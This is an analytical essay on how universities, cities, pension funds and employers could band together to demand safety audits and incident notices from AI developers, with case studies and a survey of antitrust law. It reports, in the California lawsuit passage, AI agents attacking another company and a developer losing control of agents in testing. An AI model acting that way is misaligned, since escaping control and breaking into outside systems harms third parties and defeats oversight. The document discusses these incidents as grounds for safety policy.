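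Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block work that the military considered authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

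On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018.

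If the Pentagon had spent the full contract in twelve months, it would have been worth about 1% of what Anthropic was then earning in a year. The earlier table used the same 1% level, and matching it would have taken 15 contracts the size of California State's. The Pentagon could also do things that no university can, such as cutting a company off from other firms' military work. Anthropic still refused. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the government's actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and harm its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But its revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation.

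A supporter of Johnston's rule can explain Anthropic's refusal. Its staff and many of its customers admired the limits, so dropping them would have hurt the company even though it would have lost no fees. Refusing probably also won it some customers, since QuitGPT was sending people to Claude at the time. But a supporter can always find enough hidden losses to make the rule fit. Amodei may also simply have thought the demand was wrong, and would have refused almost regardless of the consequences for the company.

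Either way, 1% of revenue was not enough to make Anthropic give up limits it cared about, so a coalition of universities should not expect the same share to secure a pause. Modest conditions are more promising, because the staff and public opinion that made it hard for Anthropic to give up its limits would make it easier for the company to accept an audit.

Just after Anthropic refused the Pentagon, OpenAI made its own deal with the military. The Pentagon got what it wanted from another developer, without changing Anthropic's position.

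### Where the buyers could go

How seriously a developer takes p depends on the buyers' alternatives. The easiest is to switch to another frontier developer. Moving from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini requires retraining staff and breaks some links to other software, but the products do similar things, and OpenAI's price cuts suggest that its rivals' customers are worth competing for. A developer that accepts the audit summary while its rivals refuse could win the whole coalition's business. If every developer refuses, this option gives the buyers no leverage.

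Buyers could switch to a Chinese open-weight model, which the American developers don't control. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The best of these models trail the leading American ones by some months, which matters little for summarizing a meeting or answering questions about parking permits.

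Running an open-source model is harder than downloading it. In December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax released M4, an open-source model with 2.74 trillion parameters, according to EconoTimes. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone fill about 2.7 terabytes of fast memory, which takes several of the most powerful servers, and MiniMax designed the model for Huawei and Alibaba chips. A big research university could run a similar model, but a small college would have to pay a cloud company to run it. Public buyers may also face political obstacles to using Chinese models. Texas, Virginia and New York banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from state government devices in 2025, mainly because of worries about data. A model running on a university's own machines sends no data to China, but a university president might be reluctant to have to explain the difference to a legislator.

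For someone worried about severe risks, the bigger problem is that an open-weight model comes with no contract. Nobody has promised audits or incident reports, and anyone with the weights can train away the safeguards. The university doesn't create this danger by downloading a model that is already public. But if it leaves OpenAI for refusing an audit and switches to a model whose maker was never asked for one, it has given up its own condition. The switch would shift the risk, and could add to it if wide use in the West encouraged Chinese developers to release stronger open-weight models.

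Universities can also build their own systems. The University of California, San Diego, runs an assistant called TritonGPT that has used open-weight models at the university's supercomputer center. EduGenAI and Internet2's gateway instead offer several suppliers' models through one service. With a gateway, staff and students still use the same interface when the university changes the model behind it. The university could send one developer 80% of its questions this month and 20% the next.

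A gateway like this would probably give the buyers more leverage than any particular rival model, because it makes the threat to leave easy to carry out, so the developer has to take it seriously. The buyers can also leave gradually. If a developer ignores their letter about audits, the ten universities might begin by moving a tenth of their use elsewhere. They would lose almost nothing, and the developer could see from its sales figures that they could move the rest.

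## Which institutions could be persuaded to join, and who decides?

Universities are the most likely first members of a buyer coalition, because faculty already argue with administrators about AI contracts and three large contracts can end in 2027. Large employers would bring far more money, and their security chiefs have the best reason to care about an AI developer's accidents. Cities mostly respond to harms that residents can see, and pension funds could help mainly by writing to the companies they invest in. But hardly anyone who has protested against an AI purchase has mentioned severe risks, so campaigners would have to add demands about those risks to disputes that other people started.

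### The University of California signs with OpenAI

University of California campuses could already buy ChatGPT through a systemwide agreement, according to the university's *OpenAI* (2024). In September 2026 administrators told the regents, who govern the university, that they wanted to offer tools from OpenAI or Anthropic to everyone. In an update, the president's office reportedly promised to consult the Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, before signing anything. Both details come from 송 (2026), *캘리포니아대 교수진, 12월 발효 앞둔 오픈AI 챗GPT 계약에 “현명하지 않다” 반발*, a Korean report that draws on the Los Angeles Times.

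The Senate's executive body, the Academic Council, says it learned on October 21 that a deal with OpenAI was close. On October 30 its chair, Susannah Scott, wrote to the university's president, James Milliken, asking for a delay. The council worried about data privacy, intellectual property and student learning, and it wanted faculty to advise on limits before the university offered ChatGPT for coursework. It did not oppose AI as such. The university's chief information officer, Van Williams, had told Scott that the negotiations were a chance to cut costs, strengthen data protection and include staff who could not afford their own licenses.

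California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. In July, around 700 of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Daily Bruin. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta calls OpenAI a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. The suit alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and then obstructed the state's investigation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). OpenAI replied that every major lab faces the same problem and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on what happened.

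Campaigners will rarely get a better opening, because the state was suing its own university's supplier over loss of control of AI, which is what AI safety groups worry about. Three days later the university announced the contract, and the Senate learned of the final decision only an hour beforehand. Scott wrote to Milliken again the next day, saying that faculty disagreed about the merits of the deal but were united in their concern about how the university had decided. Press accounts of the letter mention no objection based on the lawsuit.

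The administration says it had been discussing the partnership with faculty leaders since the spring, and Milliken said that all the campus heads fully supported it. The low price must have helped. *University of California Gives 300,000 Students Free ChatGPT and Codex* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contract covers more than 300,000 students and 265,000 faculty and staff. The university therefore pays about $2 a year per person for the basic models.

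The university did negotiate terms of its own. Williams said OpenAI may not use the university's data to improve its technology, and that the contract lets the university take legal action if OpenAI causes harm. Notice of serious incidents would have fitted easily among these terms, but there is no sign that anyone asked for it.

The faculty had little formal power over the purchase. Scott acknowledged that administrators normally handle procurement, but argued that this decision was much more serious than buying ordinary software. Greg Leazer, a professor at the Los Angeles campus, called it a major new academic policy disguised as procurement. A month earlier, the University of California Faculty Association's *AI, Overwork, and Shared Governance* (2026) had argued that AI should be "a matter of Senate authority". Faculty bodies tend to object on grounds within their authority, such as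 teaching. A developer's testing of unreleased models falls outside that authority, so safety campaigners may do better with the committees that review security and suppliers.

### California State, Colorado and Edinburgh

California State University's chief procurement officer signed the first OpenAI contract for the trustees in January 2025, according to DeHoyos's *A dirty secret in disguise*. NPR's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026) describes the contract as no-bid. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* reports that the systemwide student association had no warning of it.

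Opponents had more than a year to organize before the renewal. Their petition gathered 4,000 signatures, according to QS's *University AI contracts are renewing*. In late April 2026, students and faculty protested at 11 campuses, according to University Times' *Artificial intelligence sees strong systemwide support*. The university still renewed the contract in May.

Much of the anger focused on OpenAI because its deal was the only large financial arrangement Cal State had disclosed, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight Over AI*. The same initiative also involves Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. A safety campaign could make the same mistake by putting all its pressure on the supplier whose contract is public, even if another is less careful.

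Faculty at the University of Colorado got a bit further. Hundreds of people signed a letter of dissent against its contract, and the provost of the Boulder campus acknowledged that the university had not consulted widely, according to CPR News' *CU faculty, staff and students push back against university-controlled AI rollout* (2026). The university then postponed student access from the end of March to at least August 14, at the request of its Faculty Council, according to Axios' *CU delays ChatGPT access for students* (2026). It did not cancel anything, and staff got access on schedule. The delay is still encouraging for anyone who wants to add a safety clause, because a recognized faculty body asked for something modest that administrators could grant without breaking the contract.

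Staff who objected at the University of Edinburgh appealed to the university's own rules. Under one policy, supply chains should have plans to reduce carbon emissions, and the open letter argued that OpenAI's energy use conflicts with it. Gavin McLachlan, the university's vice-principal, chief information officer and librarian, promised to discuss the concerns with the people who wrote the letter and take the matter to the university's governance groups, Times Higher Education reported. A safety group could likewise look for a sentence about supplier risk in a university's existing policy, so that administrators would only have to apply a rule they had already accepted.

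### Thirteen objections, none about severe risks

Published letters and press reports on the four disputes contain about thirteen kinds of objection.

| Objection | Where people raised it |
|---|---|
| Jobs or workload | All four universities |
| Harm to learning | University of California, California State, Colorado |
| Too little consultation | University of California, California State, Colorado |
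| Privacy or data security | University of California, Edinburgh, Colorado |
| Mental health and other harm to users | California State, Edinburgh, Colorado |
| Bias or discrimination | California State, Edinburgh, Colorado |
| Environmental damage | California State, Edinburgh, Colorado |
| Military work or surveillance | California State, Edinburgh |
| Cost | California State, Colorado |
| Unreliable answers | California State, Colorado |
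| Intellectual property | University of California, Colorado |
| The company's openness or political influence | Edinburgh, Colorado |
| Low pay for content moderators | Edinburgh |

Someone else might group the thirteen differently, but none is about severe risks from frontier AI. Edinburgh's letter comes closest. It called the partnership "unsafe" and criticized OpenAI's record on transparency, but its safety concerns were data breaches and harm to individual users.

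Administrators didn't mention severe risks either. California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* gives data privacy as the most important reason for renewing with OpenAI, followed by continuity for people who already used ChatGPT. Price also mattered a lot, since OpenAI charged $1.60 per user a month and the closest competitor wanted $8. For the 675,000 users the new contract allows, the competitor would have cost nearly $65 million a year instead of $13 million.

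A large university with a deep discount is a poor candidate for the most demanding kind of pledge because it fears losing that discount. If California State pledged to leave OpenAI over an audit, it would have to find another $52 million a year, persuade a rival to match OpenAI's price, or take ChatGPT away from students, and OpenAI's negotiators know this. Such a university could still ask for an audit summary.

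Universities also fear that staff will use free AI tools instead. At the University of Colorado Boulder, about 28,000 people had already registered for public AI tools with university email addresses, and administrators argued that this put the university's data at risk. Over time, a university could depend less on one supplier by running its own system. The University of California and the state's community colleges are discussing expanding theirs, mainly to save money and protect data, according to LAist's *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026).

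### The calendar for 2027

All three American contracts offer a chance to leave in 2027, though at different times. Colorado's three-year contract is renewed annually, depending on faculty feedback and evidence of academic value. The university signed in February 2026, so its next decision is probably early in the year. California State can cancel annually with advance notice, according to LAist. Its previous subscription ended in June 2026, so its next chance to leave is probably in the summer. The University of California's contract ends on December 1, 2027.

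Faculty would need to make their request months before each date. Once negotiations begin, administrators can argue, as Williams did, that the university would lose a good offer by delaying. Universities also prefer to introduce new systems at particular points in the academic year. The University of Kent chose OpenAI on February 10, 2026 to supply a platform worth £3.26 million before tax and wanted it running by about April, according to a notice on Find a Tender (2026). The UK government publishes these notices, so campaigners there can find out what a university bought and estimate when it will buy again.

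Some committees could take up a safety clause without any protest. California State has an advisory subcommittee on privacy, security and procurement, and all three of the university's AI subcommittees unanimously recommended the OpenAI renewal. UCR Academic Senate's *UCR Joint Senate-Administrative Council on Artificial Intelligence* describes a council at the Riverside campus that lets faculty needs drive the choice of AI tools. A computer scientist on such a committee could propose an incident clause in one meeting. That would probably accomplish more than another petition, if the committee's advice reaches the negotiators in time.

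### Cities respond to what residents can see

In a city, department heads can usually sign small contracts themselves, while larger ones need a council vote. A mayor or city manager can often block either kind. Elected officials want to avoid angry residents and bad headlines, and they fear paying more or losing a service people use.

In June 2026, 29 of New York City's 51 council members signed a letter asking the city's schools to pause adopting AI, according to GovTech's *New York City Council Asks Schools to Pause AI Adoption* (2026). They told the mayor that the city's AI guidance had not involved parents and teachers enough or addressed worries about student data. In September, the city banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, Education Week reported.

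We can't tell how much the letter contributed to New York's ban. But together they show that a majority of a large city council can agree to slow down AI when the issue is children, and that a school system can go further than most AI safety groups would think to ask. Neither the letter's reported complaints nor the bans deal with how developers test their models. The bans restrict what students do and impose no conditions on suppliers.

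Campaigns against surveillance contracts come closer to a buyer coalition. Flock Safety sells cameras that read license plates and let police forces search each other's records. In 2025 Austin, Texas, let its Flock contract expire after community groups objected. Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract in August, after a state audit found that Flock had given federal border agents access to Illinois data. Residents of both cities worried about immigration enforcement as well as privacy. In response to the audit's findings, Flock paused its pilot programs with federal agencies.

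So Flock did change something while its city customers were leaving. But as with Google in the Netherlands, a public authority had accused it of breaking the law, which probably mattered more than the lost contracts, since Flock had thousands of other customers. The complaint was also far easier to explain than a developer's safety framework, because people could see the cameras on their own streets and knew which neighbors might be in danger.

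Denver shows why campaigners need to know who can approve a contract. In May 2025 its council unanimously rejected a $666,000 extension of the city's contract with Flock, which supplies license-plate cameras. The mayor later kept the cameras running under a free extension, which didn't need the council's approval. AI subscriptions are often small enough to avoid a council vote too, so a mayor could buy one even if the council supported the campaign's safety conditions. A council could prevent this by passing a rule for all AI purchases instead of voting on one contract.

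Activists could realistically start by asking most cities to add a question about the underlying model's developer to the form that suppliers already fill in. A city that has just had a bad experience with a supplier might go further. In California, the attorney general's suit against OpenAI could also lead cities to go further, since officials can cite it without taking a view on superintelligence.

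### Pension funds can write to thousands of customers

A pension fund buys AI for its own staff, often a few hundred people, but it may own shares in thousands of companies. Some of these companies sell AI, but far more buy it, and the fund could ask the buyers to buy AI only on safety conditions.

For example, a fund might write to every company it holds shares in that spends more than $10 million a year on AI. It could ask which developers the company depends on, whether its contracts require prompt notice of serious incidents, and whether its board has seen an external audit of each developer. The same letter could reach hundreds of large employers, and they could answer without revealing trade secrets.

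In 2023, Norway's Government Pension Fund Global published its expectations for how the roughly 9,000 companies it owns shares in should handle AI. It wanted boards to take responsibility for AI, and companies to manage its risks and be open about how they use it. The fund is the world's largest sovereign wealth fund and, despite its name, pays no individual pensions. Its staff use Claude, so it could put an incident clause into its own contract before asking others to do the same.

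American unions have also used pension investments to press companies on AI. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, proposed that Apple, Netflix and other companies report on their use of AI and any ethical guidelines they follow. It made the proposals through index funds that union pension plans invest in. The Apple and Netflix proposals failed, with about 37.5% and 43% of the votes respectively, but managers can hardly ignore that much support.

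These examples show that funds are willing to question companies about the AI they use, but the funds asked about ethics, jobs and oversight, not whether the AI's developer had followed its safety framework. A company could also answer a fund's letter without changing what it buys.

At a pension fund, trustees set the policy, and investment staff or outside managers usually meet companies and cast the votes. Members, unions and public employers often choose some of the trustees, so campaigners can also approach trustees through these groups. The best time to approach a fund is autumn, because most large American companies hold their annual meetings in spring and shareholders must submit proposals months earlier. Trustees fear lower returns and accusations of using members' savings for politics, and their legal duties limit what they can do. Many funds also profit from the AI boom through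 their shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, so they may prefer asking companies about risk to supporting anything that would slow sales.

### What employers got from hospitals

The Leapfrog Group is the best precedent for large employers acting together on safety. General Motors, General Electric and other large companies launched it in November 2000. A year earlier, the Institute of Medicine had estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. The employers paid for much of this care through health insurance, and their own workers were among the patients dying.

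Leapfrog began with three standards. Doctors should order medicines through a computer that catches mistakes. Critical care specialists should run intensive care units. Patients who need certain risky operations should go to hospitals that perform many of them. Researchers working with the group estimated that city hospitals would save about 58,300 lives a year if they all met these standards. Leapfrog asked hospitals to report their progress in a voluntary survey and published the answers under each hospital's name.

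The standards were precise. A hospital met the first only if doctors entered at least 75% of medication orders by computer and tests showed that the system caught common serious errors. Tyler Johnston found that demands on AI companies lacked this kind of precision.

Hospitals were still slow to adopt computer ordering for medicines, and a national survey published in 2009 found that only 17% had fully introduced it. That year Congress offered hospitals billions of dollars to adopt electronic records, with computer ordering among the requirements, and it soon became normal. Employers' requests through Leapfrog had helped make the idea familiar, but it took public money to get most hospitals to adopt it.

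It is also unclear how well the group's measures identified safe hospitals. Ashish Jha and colleagues found in 2008 that hospitals that had adopted its standards gave somewhat better care for common conditions such as heart attacks, but better hospitals may have adopted the standards sooner. The next year Leslie Kernisan and colleagues compared 155 hospitals' scores on a later, broader survey of safe practices. About 2% of patients died in both the lowest-scoring and the highest-scoring quarter of hospitals. The hospitals reported these practices themselves, which is another reason for AI buyers to want an outside auditor and not just a questionnaire.

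Leapfrog now also gives hospitals letter grades for safety, and it has used other data to grade hospitals that declined its survey. Buyers could do the same with AI developers, so that refusing to answer would not protect a developer from a bad grade. They should expect disputes over the method, though. Several Florida hospitals that had stopped taking part sued Leapfrog over their grades in 2025.

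AI buyers can change suppliers more easily than Leapfrog's members could. An employer's technology department can move everyone to a different chatbot, but an employer can hardly forbid a sick worker to use the local hospital. Leapfrog's members had a stronger incentive to act, though, because improving hospital safety directly helped their own workers and might save the employer money. If an employer reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe, nearly all the benefit goes to people outside the company.

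### Security chiefs, banks and unions

In most large companies, the technology department or a business unit picks an AI product and the purchasing department negotiates the price. The security and legal teams can usually delay or stop the deal. These teams fear being blamed for an accident, while the business units fear losing a useful tool that their competitors have.

Security chiefs are the most promising allies. In the Hugging Face case, one company's AI had hacked another company, and a security chief doesn't need to believe in superintelligence to want a warning if that happens again. Some are also willing to criticize suppliers in public. In April 2025 Patrick Opet, who ran security at JPMorgan Chase, published an open letter telling software suppliers to put security ahead of releasing new features quickly. It is hard to know whether suppliers changed anything because of the letter,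 but the bank spends billions of dollars a year on technology, so they probably read it.

Banks and insurers may be the best employers to approach first. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required them to include inspection and audit rights in contracts for technology that supports their critical functions. These audits cover only the service the bank buys, but banks' lawyers already know how to negotiate audit clauses, and developers that want European banks as customers already have to accept some inspection.

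Unions have a different route, because they can bargain with the employer over AI. The California Faculty Association, the union for California State's faculty, proposed a separate article on AI for its contract and sponsored a state bill to protect employees from AI, according to its *CSU AI Contractor OpenAI Partners with Trump’s Department of War*. Its main concern is its members' jobs and working conditions. The safety condition closest to a union's usual work is protection for whistleblowers at the AI developer, which a union could support out of solidarity. Bargaining over access to unreleased models would be less natural for a union.

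Campaigners will usually need someone inside a private company to tell them when it is about to sign a contract, because companies don't publish these dates, though public universities often must.

### Which harms make people act?

The Social Change Lab, a British research group, tested which AI harms make people willing to act, and published the results in March 2026. In a preregistered randomized trial, 3,467 British adults read about different harms and then answered questions about what they would do. On an index combining their answers, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest score.

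More than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial, so the study measured some behavior as well as opinions. It is good evidence that a campaign for the general public should not start with the risk of extinction.

The trial is weaker evidence about buyers. Its participants were members of the public, while the person who decides on a clause is usually a chief information officer or a lawyer, who can agree to one without being angry enough to march. Extinction may also have scored badly because people could see nothing useful to do about it. A specific request, such as asking vendors to email customers within 72 hours of a serious incident, might help. As far as anyone has reported, the trial did not test such requests.

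Still, the ranking fits the university disputes well, where the objections were about jobs, the environment, students and privacy. A safety group that wants many supporters will need to work with people who care about those issues. At California State, people with these concerns gathered 4,000 signatures and protested at 11 campuses without help from any known AI safety group.

The main danger in joining these coalitions is that they often demand the opposite. A coalition that wants a university to cancel its OpenAI contract may regard an audit clause as an excuse for keeping it. If the coalition wins, the university may move to another supplier without asking for an audit. If it loses, administrators can offer the easiest concession on a long list, such as more training or a privacy notice, and drop the safety demand. Some of the other demands would also put off potential members. Opposing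 military work may help at Edinburgh, but would make it very hard to persuade a conservative city council to join.

Adding a safety demand probably wouldn't make people care less about other harms. In experiments with about 10,800 people in the US and UK, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms.

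The best compromise is a condition that serves several groups. An incident clause could require the developer to tell the university about data breaches, serious harm to users and any case in which a model gets into an outside system. Privacy advocates, mental health campaigners and AI safety groups would each get something they want, and the university would have to negotiate only one clause. The safety group should insist that the clause cover models getting into outside systems, because the developer's lawyers will try to limit it to data breaches, which developers are used to reporting.

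### Waiting for the others to sign

Even an institution that likes the idea has a reason to stay out. If ten universities persuade a developer to publish an audit summary, an eleventh can read it without having gone through awkward negotiations or risked its discount. This is the free-rider problem, and if every university reasons this way, none will ask for the audit. Signing first is even less attractive, because the developer can easily refuse a single university.

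A threshold pledge deals with the fear of going first. Each university signs now, but the pledge takes effect only when enough others have signed. For the ten universities from the earlier example, it might say:

> We will not renew an AI contract with a developer that refuses to send customers a yearly audit summary. This pledge takes effect once at least ten universities have signed it and their AI contracts are together worth at least $5 million a year. If that has not happened by June 30, 2027, the pledge binds nobody.

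The amount of money matters as well as the number of signatures, because ten small colleges might spend less than one large university. A trusted organization could keep the names private until the threshold is met, so that an administrator who signs wouldn't annoy a supplier if too few others join. But public records laws might prevent public universities from promising secrecy.

The organizers also need to approach many more universities than the threshold of ten. Suppose each university has a 60% chance of signing, independently of the others. The chance of getting ten signatures is about 40% if the organizers ask 15 universities and about 87% if they ask 20. In reality, universities copy each other, so the pledge might reach ten quickly after a few famous universities sign, or it might never get started.

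If buyers are bound only once enough of them have joined, a high threshold may never be met, but a low one gives the developer little to fear. Since 2007, American states have been joining an agreement to elect the president by national popular vote, which binds them only when they control 270 electoral votes. By 2024 they had reached 209, so members had lost nothing by joining, but the agreement had not changed how the country elects its president.

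Reaching the threshold also doesn't guarantee that signers will keep their promise. The Free State Project asked libertarians to promise to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 people had promised the same. It got its 20,000th signature in 2016, but several years later well under half of the signers had moved. A university might be more likely to keep its pledge, because it could tie the pledge to a renewal date and write it into the tender, but the pledge would mean little if the president who signed it could quietly grant an exception.

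The threshold does not prevent free riding either, since an eleventh university still gets the summary without signing. The coalition could reserve some benefits for members, such as a private briefing from the auditor or a place in a shared gateway that makes it cheaper to switch models. The developer will probably offer discounts to win members back. If exactly ten universities have signed, winning back one would cancel the pledge for all. The organizers should therefore keep recruiting after the tenth signature, and the pledge should say that once it has taken effect, it stays in force even if a member leaves.

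## What does the law allow buyers to agree on?

American law gives institutional buyers broad freedom to ask for the same safety conditions, as long as each one decides for itself whether to insist on them. A joint pledge to buy nothing from a developer that refuses is riskier. A small coalition would probably win a lawsuit over such a pledge, but defending the case might end the coalition. Public buyers must also connect a condition to what they are buying, which is difficult when the condition covers everything a developer does, especially in Europe.

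### When refusing to buy becomes a boycott

A university acting alone may stop buying from OpenAI for almost any reason, but antitrust law becomes relevant when several universities agree to stop. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. One such agreement is a group boycott, in which buyers or sellers agree not to deal with someone. These boycotts are a concern because they could drive a company out of the market or force terms on it that no single customer could get. A company that suffers from an illegal agreement can sue for three times its losses.

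Courts treat some boycotts as automatically illegal, usually those in which companies try to cut off a competitor. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a buying cooperative of office-supply shops had not automatically broken the law by expelling a member. The Court reasoned that such cooperatives usually save money, and that expulsion is most likely to harm competition when the group has market power or controls something its competitors need.

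The ten universities from the earlier example would probably get this more lenient treatment, because they don't compete with AI developers. Their $5 million a year is only about 0.01% of OpenAI's revenue, so it would be hard to show that they had harmed competition. But a coalition's legal position gets worse as its leverage grows, so a few dozen of Anthropic's largest customers would need much more careful legal advice than the universities would.

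Universities can't rely on their non-profit status to exempt them from antitrust law. In 1991 the Justice Department sued MIT and the Ivy League universities for agreeing on financial aid offers. An appeals court held that antitrust law applied, but required the trial judge to consider the agreement's educational benefits. Public buyers have more protection. State governments are largely immune, public universities often share some of that immunity, and a 1984 law protects cities from antitrust damages, though a court can still order them to end an illegal agreement.

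Joint purchasing is legally safest when the group buys a small share of the market. In 1996 the federal antitrust agencies told hospitals that they would normally not challenge a joint purchasing group if it accounted for less than 35% of all sales of the product and the joint purchases cost less than 20% of each competing member's revenue. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, but the thresholds are still useful for comparison. Even a coalition of every American college would account for far less than 35% of OpenAI's sales.

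Shared standards create antitrust risk when a supplier's competitors control them. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a heater manufacturer complained that a gas industry association, whose members included its competitors, had denied it a seal of approval without objective tests. Gas utilities then refused to supply gas for its heaters. The Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. A buyer coalition should therefore publish its criteria, apply them to everyone, and keep AI developers from writing or funding them. If Anthropic helped draft a pledge that it already met and OpenAI didn't, OpenAI could argue that a competitor had organized the boycott.

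### What the Justice Department approved in 2011

The best precedent for a common clause is the Designated Suppliers Program, which would have required clothing companies to use factories that paid a living wage. When the Justice Department declined to clear it, Nova told universities in *Designated Suppliers Program* (2008) that a future administration might well be friendlier, and a later one was.

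The Worker Rights Consortium's lawyers sent their formal request on December 15, 2011, and Sharis Pozen, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, answered the next day. The two sides must have had their substantive discussion earlier, since *Designated Suppliers Program* (Nova, 2012) mentions modest changes that the consortium made on the department's guidance.

Pozen (2011) found that the program was unlikely to harm competition much. Each university and clothing company could decide whether to use the proposed terms, so the program would probably have little effect on how universities competed over licenses. It would probably have little effect on clothing sales too, and the factories employed only a tiny part of the workforce. The program might help competition, because companies could compete for customers who wanted assurance that workers had been treated fairly.

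An optional audit clause fits this reasoning well. It would help customers compare developers on safety, and it interferes less with prices than the clothing program did, because it does not set the price of a ChatGPT subscription. Under the clothing program, the consortium expected living wages to average about three times what comparable factories paid, and an arbitrator would have settled disputes over what companies should pay the factories.

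But Pozen was reviewing optional terms, and the letter doesn't show that the department would have accepted a promise to boycott companies that rejected them. The letter also describes only what the department intended to do at the time, based on the facts it had been given. It doesn't bind a court or stop a private company from suing. A coalition could ask for its own letter, but a refusal would deter cautious universities.

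In 2006 the department also approved a database in which clothing companies could share what they knew about factory conditions. Wiggin and Dana's *DOJ Approves Fair Factories Clearinghouse* (2006) credits the approval to strict controls against anticompetitive use. Universities could likewise share developers' answers about audits with fairly little legal risk, but sharing what each university plans to pay would be riskier.

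### How GARM closed

A coalition with a good legal case but little money may still have to shut down, as the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) did. The World Federation of Advertisers launched GARM in 2019 to set common standards for keeping ads away from harmful content. In August 2024 Elon Musk's company X, formerly Twitter, sued the federation and several advertisers, accusing them of using GARM to withhold billions of dollars in advertising. Two days later, GARM announced that it was shutting down because it couldn't afford to fight the lawsuit, according to Webster (2024), in *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down*.

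The defendants won the first round in March 2026, when Jane Boyle, a federal judge in Dallas, dismissed the case. American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges Fifth Circuit to Clarify Antitrust Injury Doctrine* explains that Boyle found X had shown neither harm to competition nor an "antitrust injury", the kind of loss that antitrust law exists to prevent. According to TechSpot, a measurable benefit to competing social networks would have been an example of such an injury.

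The victory came too late to save GARM. Sriram (2026) reported in July, in *X, World Federation of Advertisers Settle Litigation Over GARM Dispute*, that the federation had settled with X and had said it would not revive GARM or create anything similar.

X's appeal to revive its claims against ten advertisers was still pending in November. The Justice Department supported X in August, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). The advertisers, including Mars, CVS and Nestlé, replied that X had simply lost customers to its competitors, according to Law360's *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*.

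The appeal matters to AI buyers because it could affect who can sue them. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, argues that joint bargaining by buyers harms the seller directly, so the seller can sue even if none of its competitors took part. The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, also thinks X has alleged the right kind of injury, but takes no position on whether the boycott harmed competition. If the appeals court agrees with them, an AI developer suing buyers could more easily show the right kind of injury, but it would still have to show harm to competition.

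The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, alleged in an April 2026 complaint that, starting in 2018, the six largest advertising agencies adopted common "brand safety" standards instead of competing with different ones, according to Proskauer. The complaint names GARM as one of two bodies through which they did this. WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled without admitting wrongdoing, as Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu* reports. Omnicom and IPG had accepted an order in 2025 as part of their merger.

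Havas, the last of the six, settled later with the FTC and eight states, including Florida and Texas. The settlement order forbids agreements that set common brand safety standards or restrict advertising on political grounds. A judge approved the order, but no court has tested the FTC's theory at trial.

An important difference is that agencies compete to sell advertisers a service that includes brand safety, while universities don't compete to sell safe AI. Individual refusals also remain legal. Omnicom may still use a list of excluded publishers if a client asks for one, according to Public Knowledge's *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*. Still, the FTC treated a shared standard as the offense, so a common clause looks somewhat legally riskier than it did in 2011.

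Most AI developers would hesitate to sue their own customers. But X sued its customers, and its owner, SpaceX, also owns the AI developer xAI.

### What activists may say to buyers

The First Amendment protects activists far better than it protects the buyers they persuade. Activists may publish criticism of a developer, write to a university president or call for a boycott. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the Supreme Court threw out damages against Black residents of a Mississippi county who had boycotted white merchants to demand equal treatment. It held that the Constitution protects a nonviolent boycott for political change.

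A 1980 appeals court case involved something closer to a buyer coalition. The National Organization for Women had persuaded other organizations not to hold conventions in states that hadn't ratified the Equal Rights Amendment. Missouri, which was losing convention business, sued under antitrust law. The court sided with the women's organization because the campaign's aim was political.

In 1990, however, the Supreme Court ruled that a boycott by a group of Washington lawyers who defended poor clients was illegal. The lawyers had refused new cases until the city raised their fees. Higher fees might have benefited their clients, but the lawyers would also have earned more. Universities that ask for an audit gain no money from it. If they demand a 20% discount in the same pledge, they will look much more like the lawyers, so they should keep prices out of the pledge.

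Even a purely political refusal to buy may lack protection. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld an Arkansas law that made state contractors promise not to boycott Israel, reasoning that declining to buy something isn't in itself speech.

Antitrust law also generally lets people ask the government for things, so a letter to a city council or public university is fairly safe. Activists take on more risk if they organize the agreement between buyers, for example by telling each university which others have promised to refuse a supplier.

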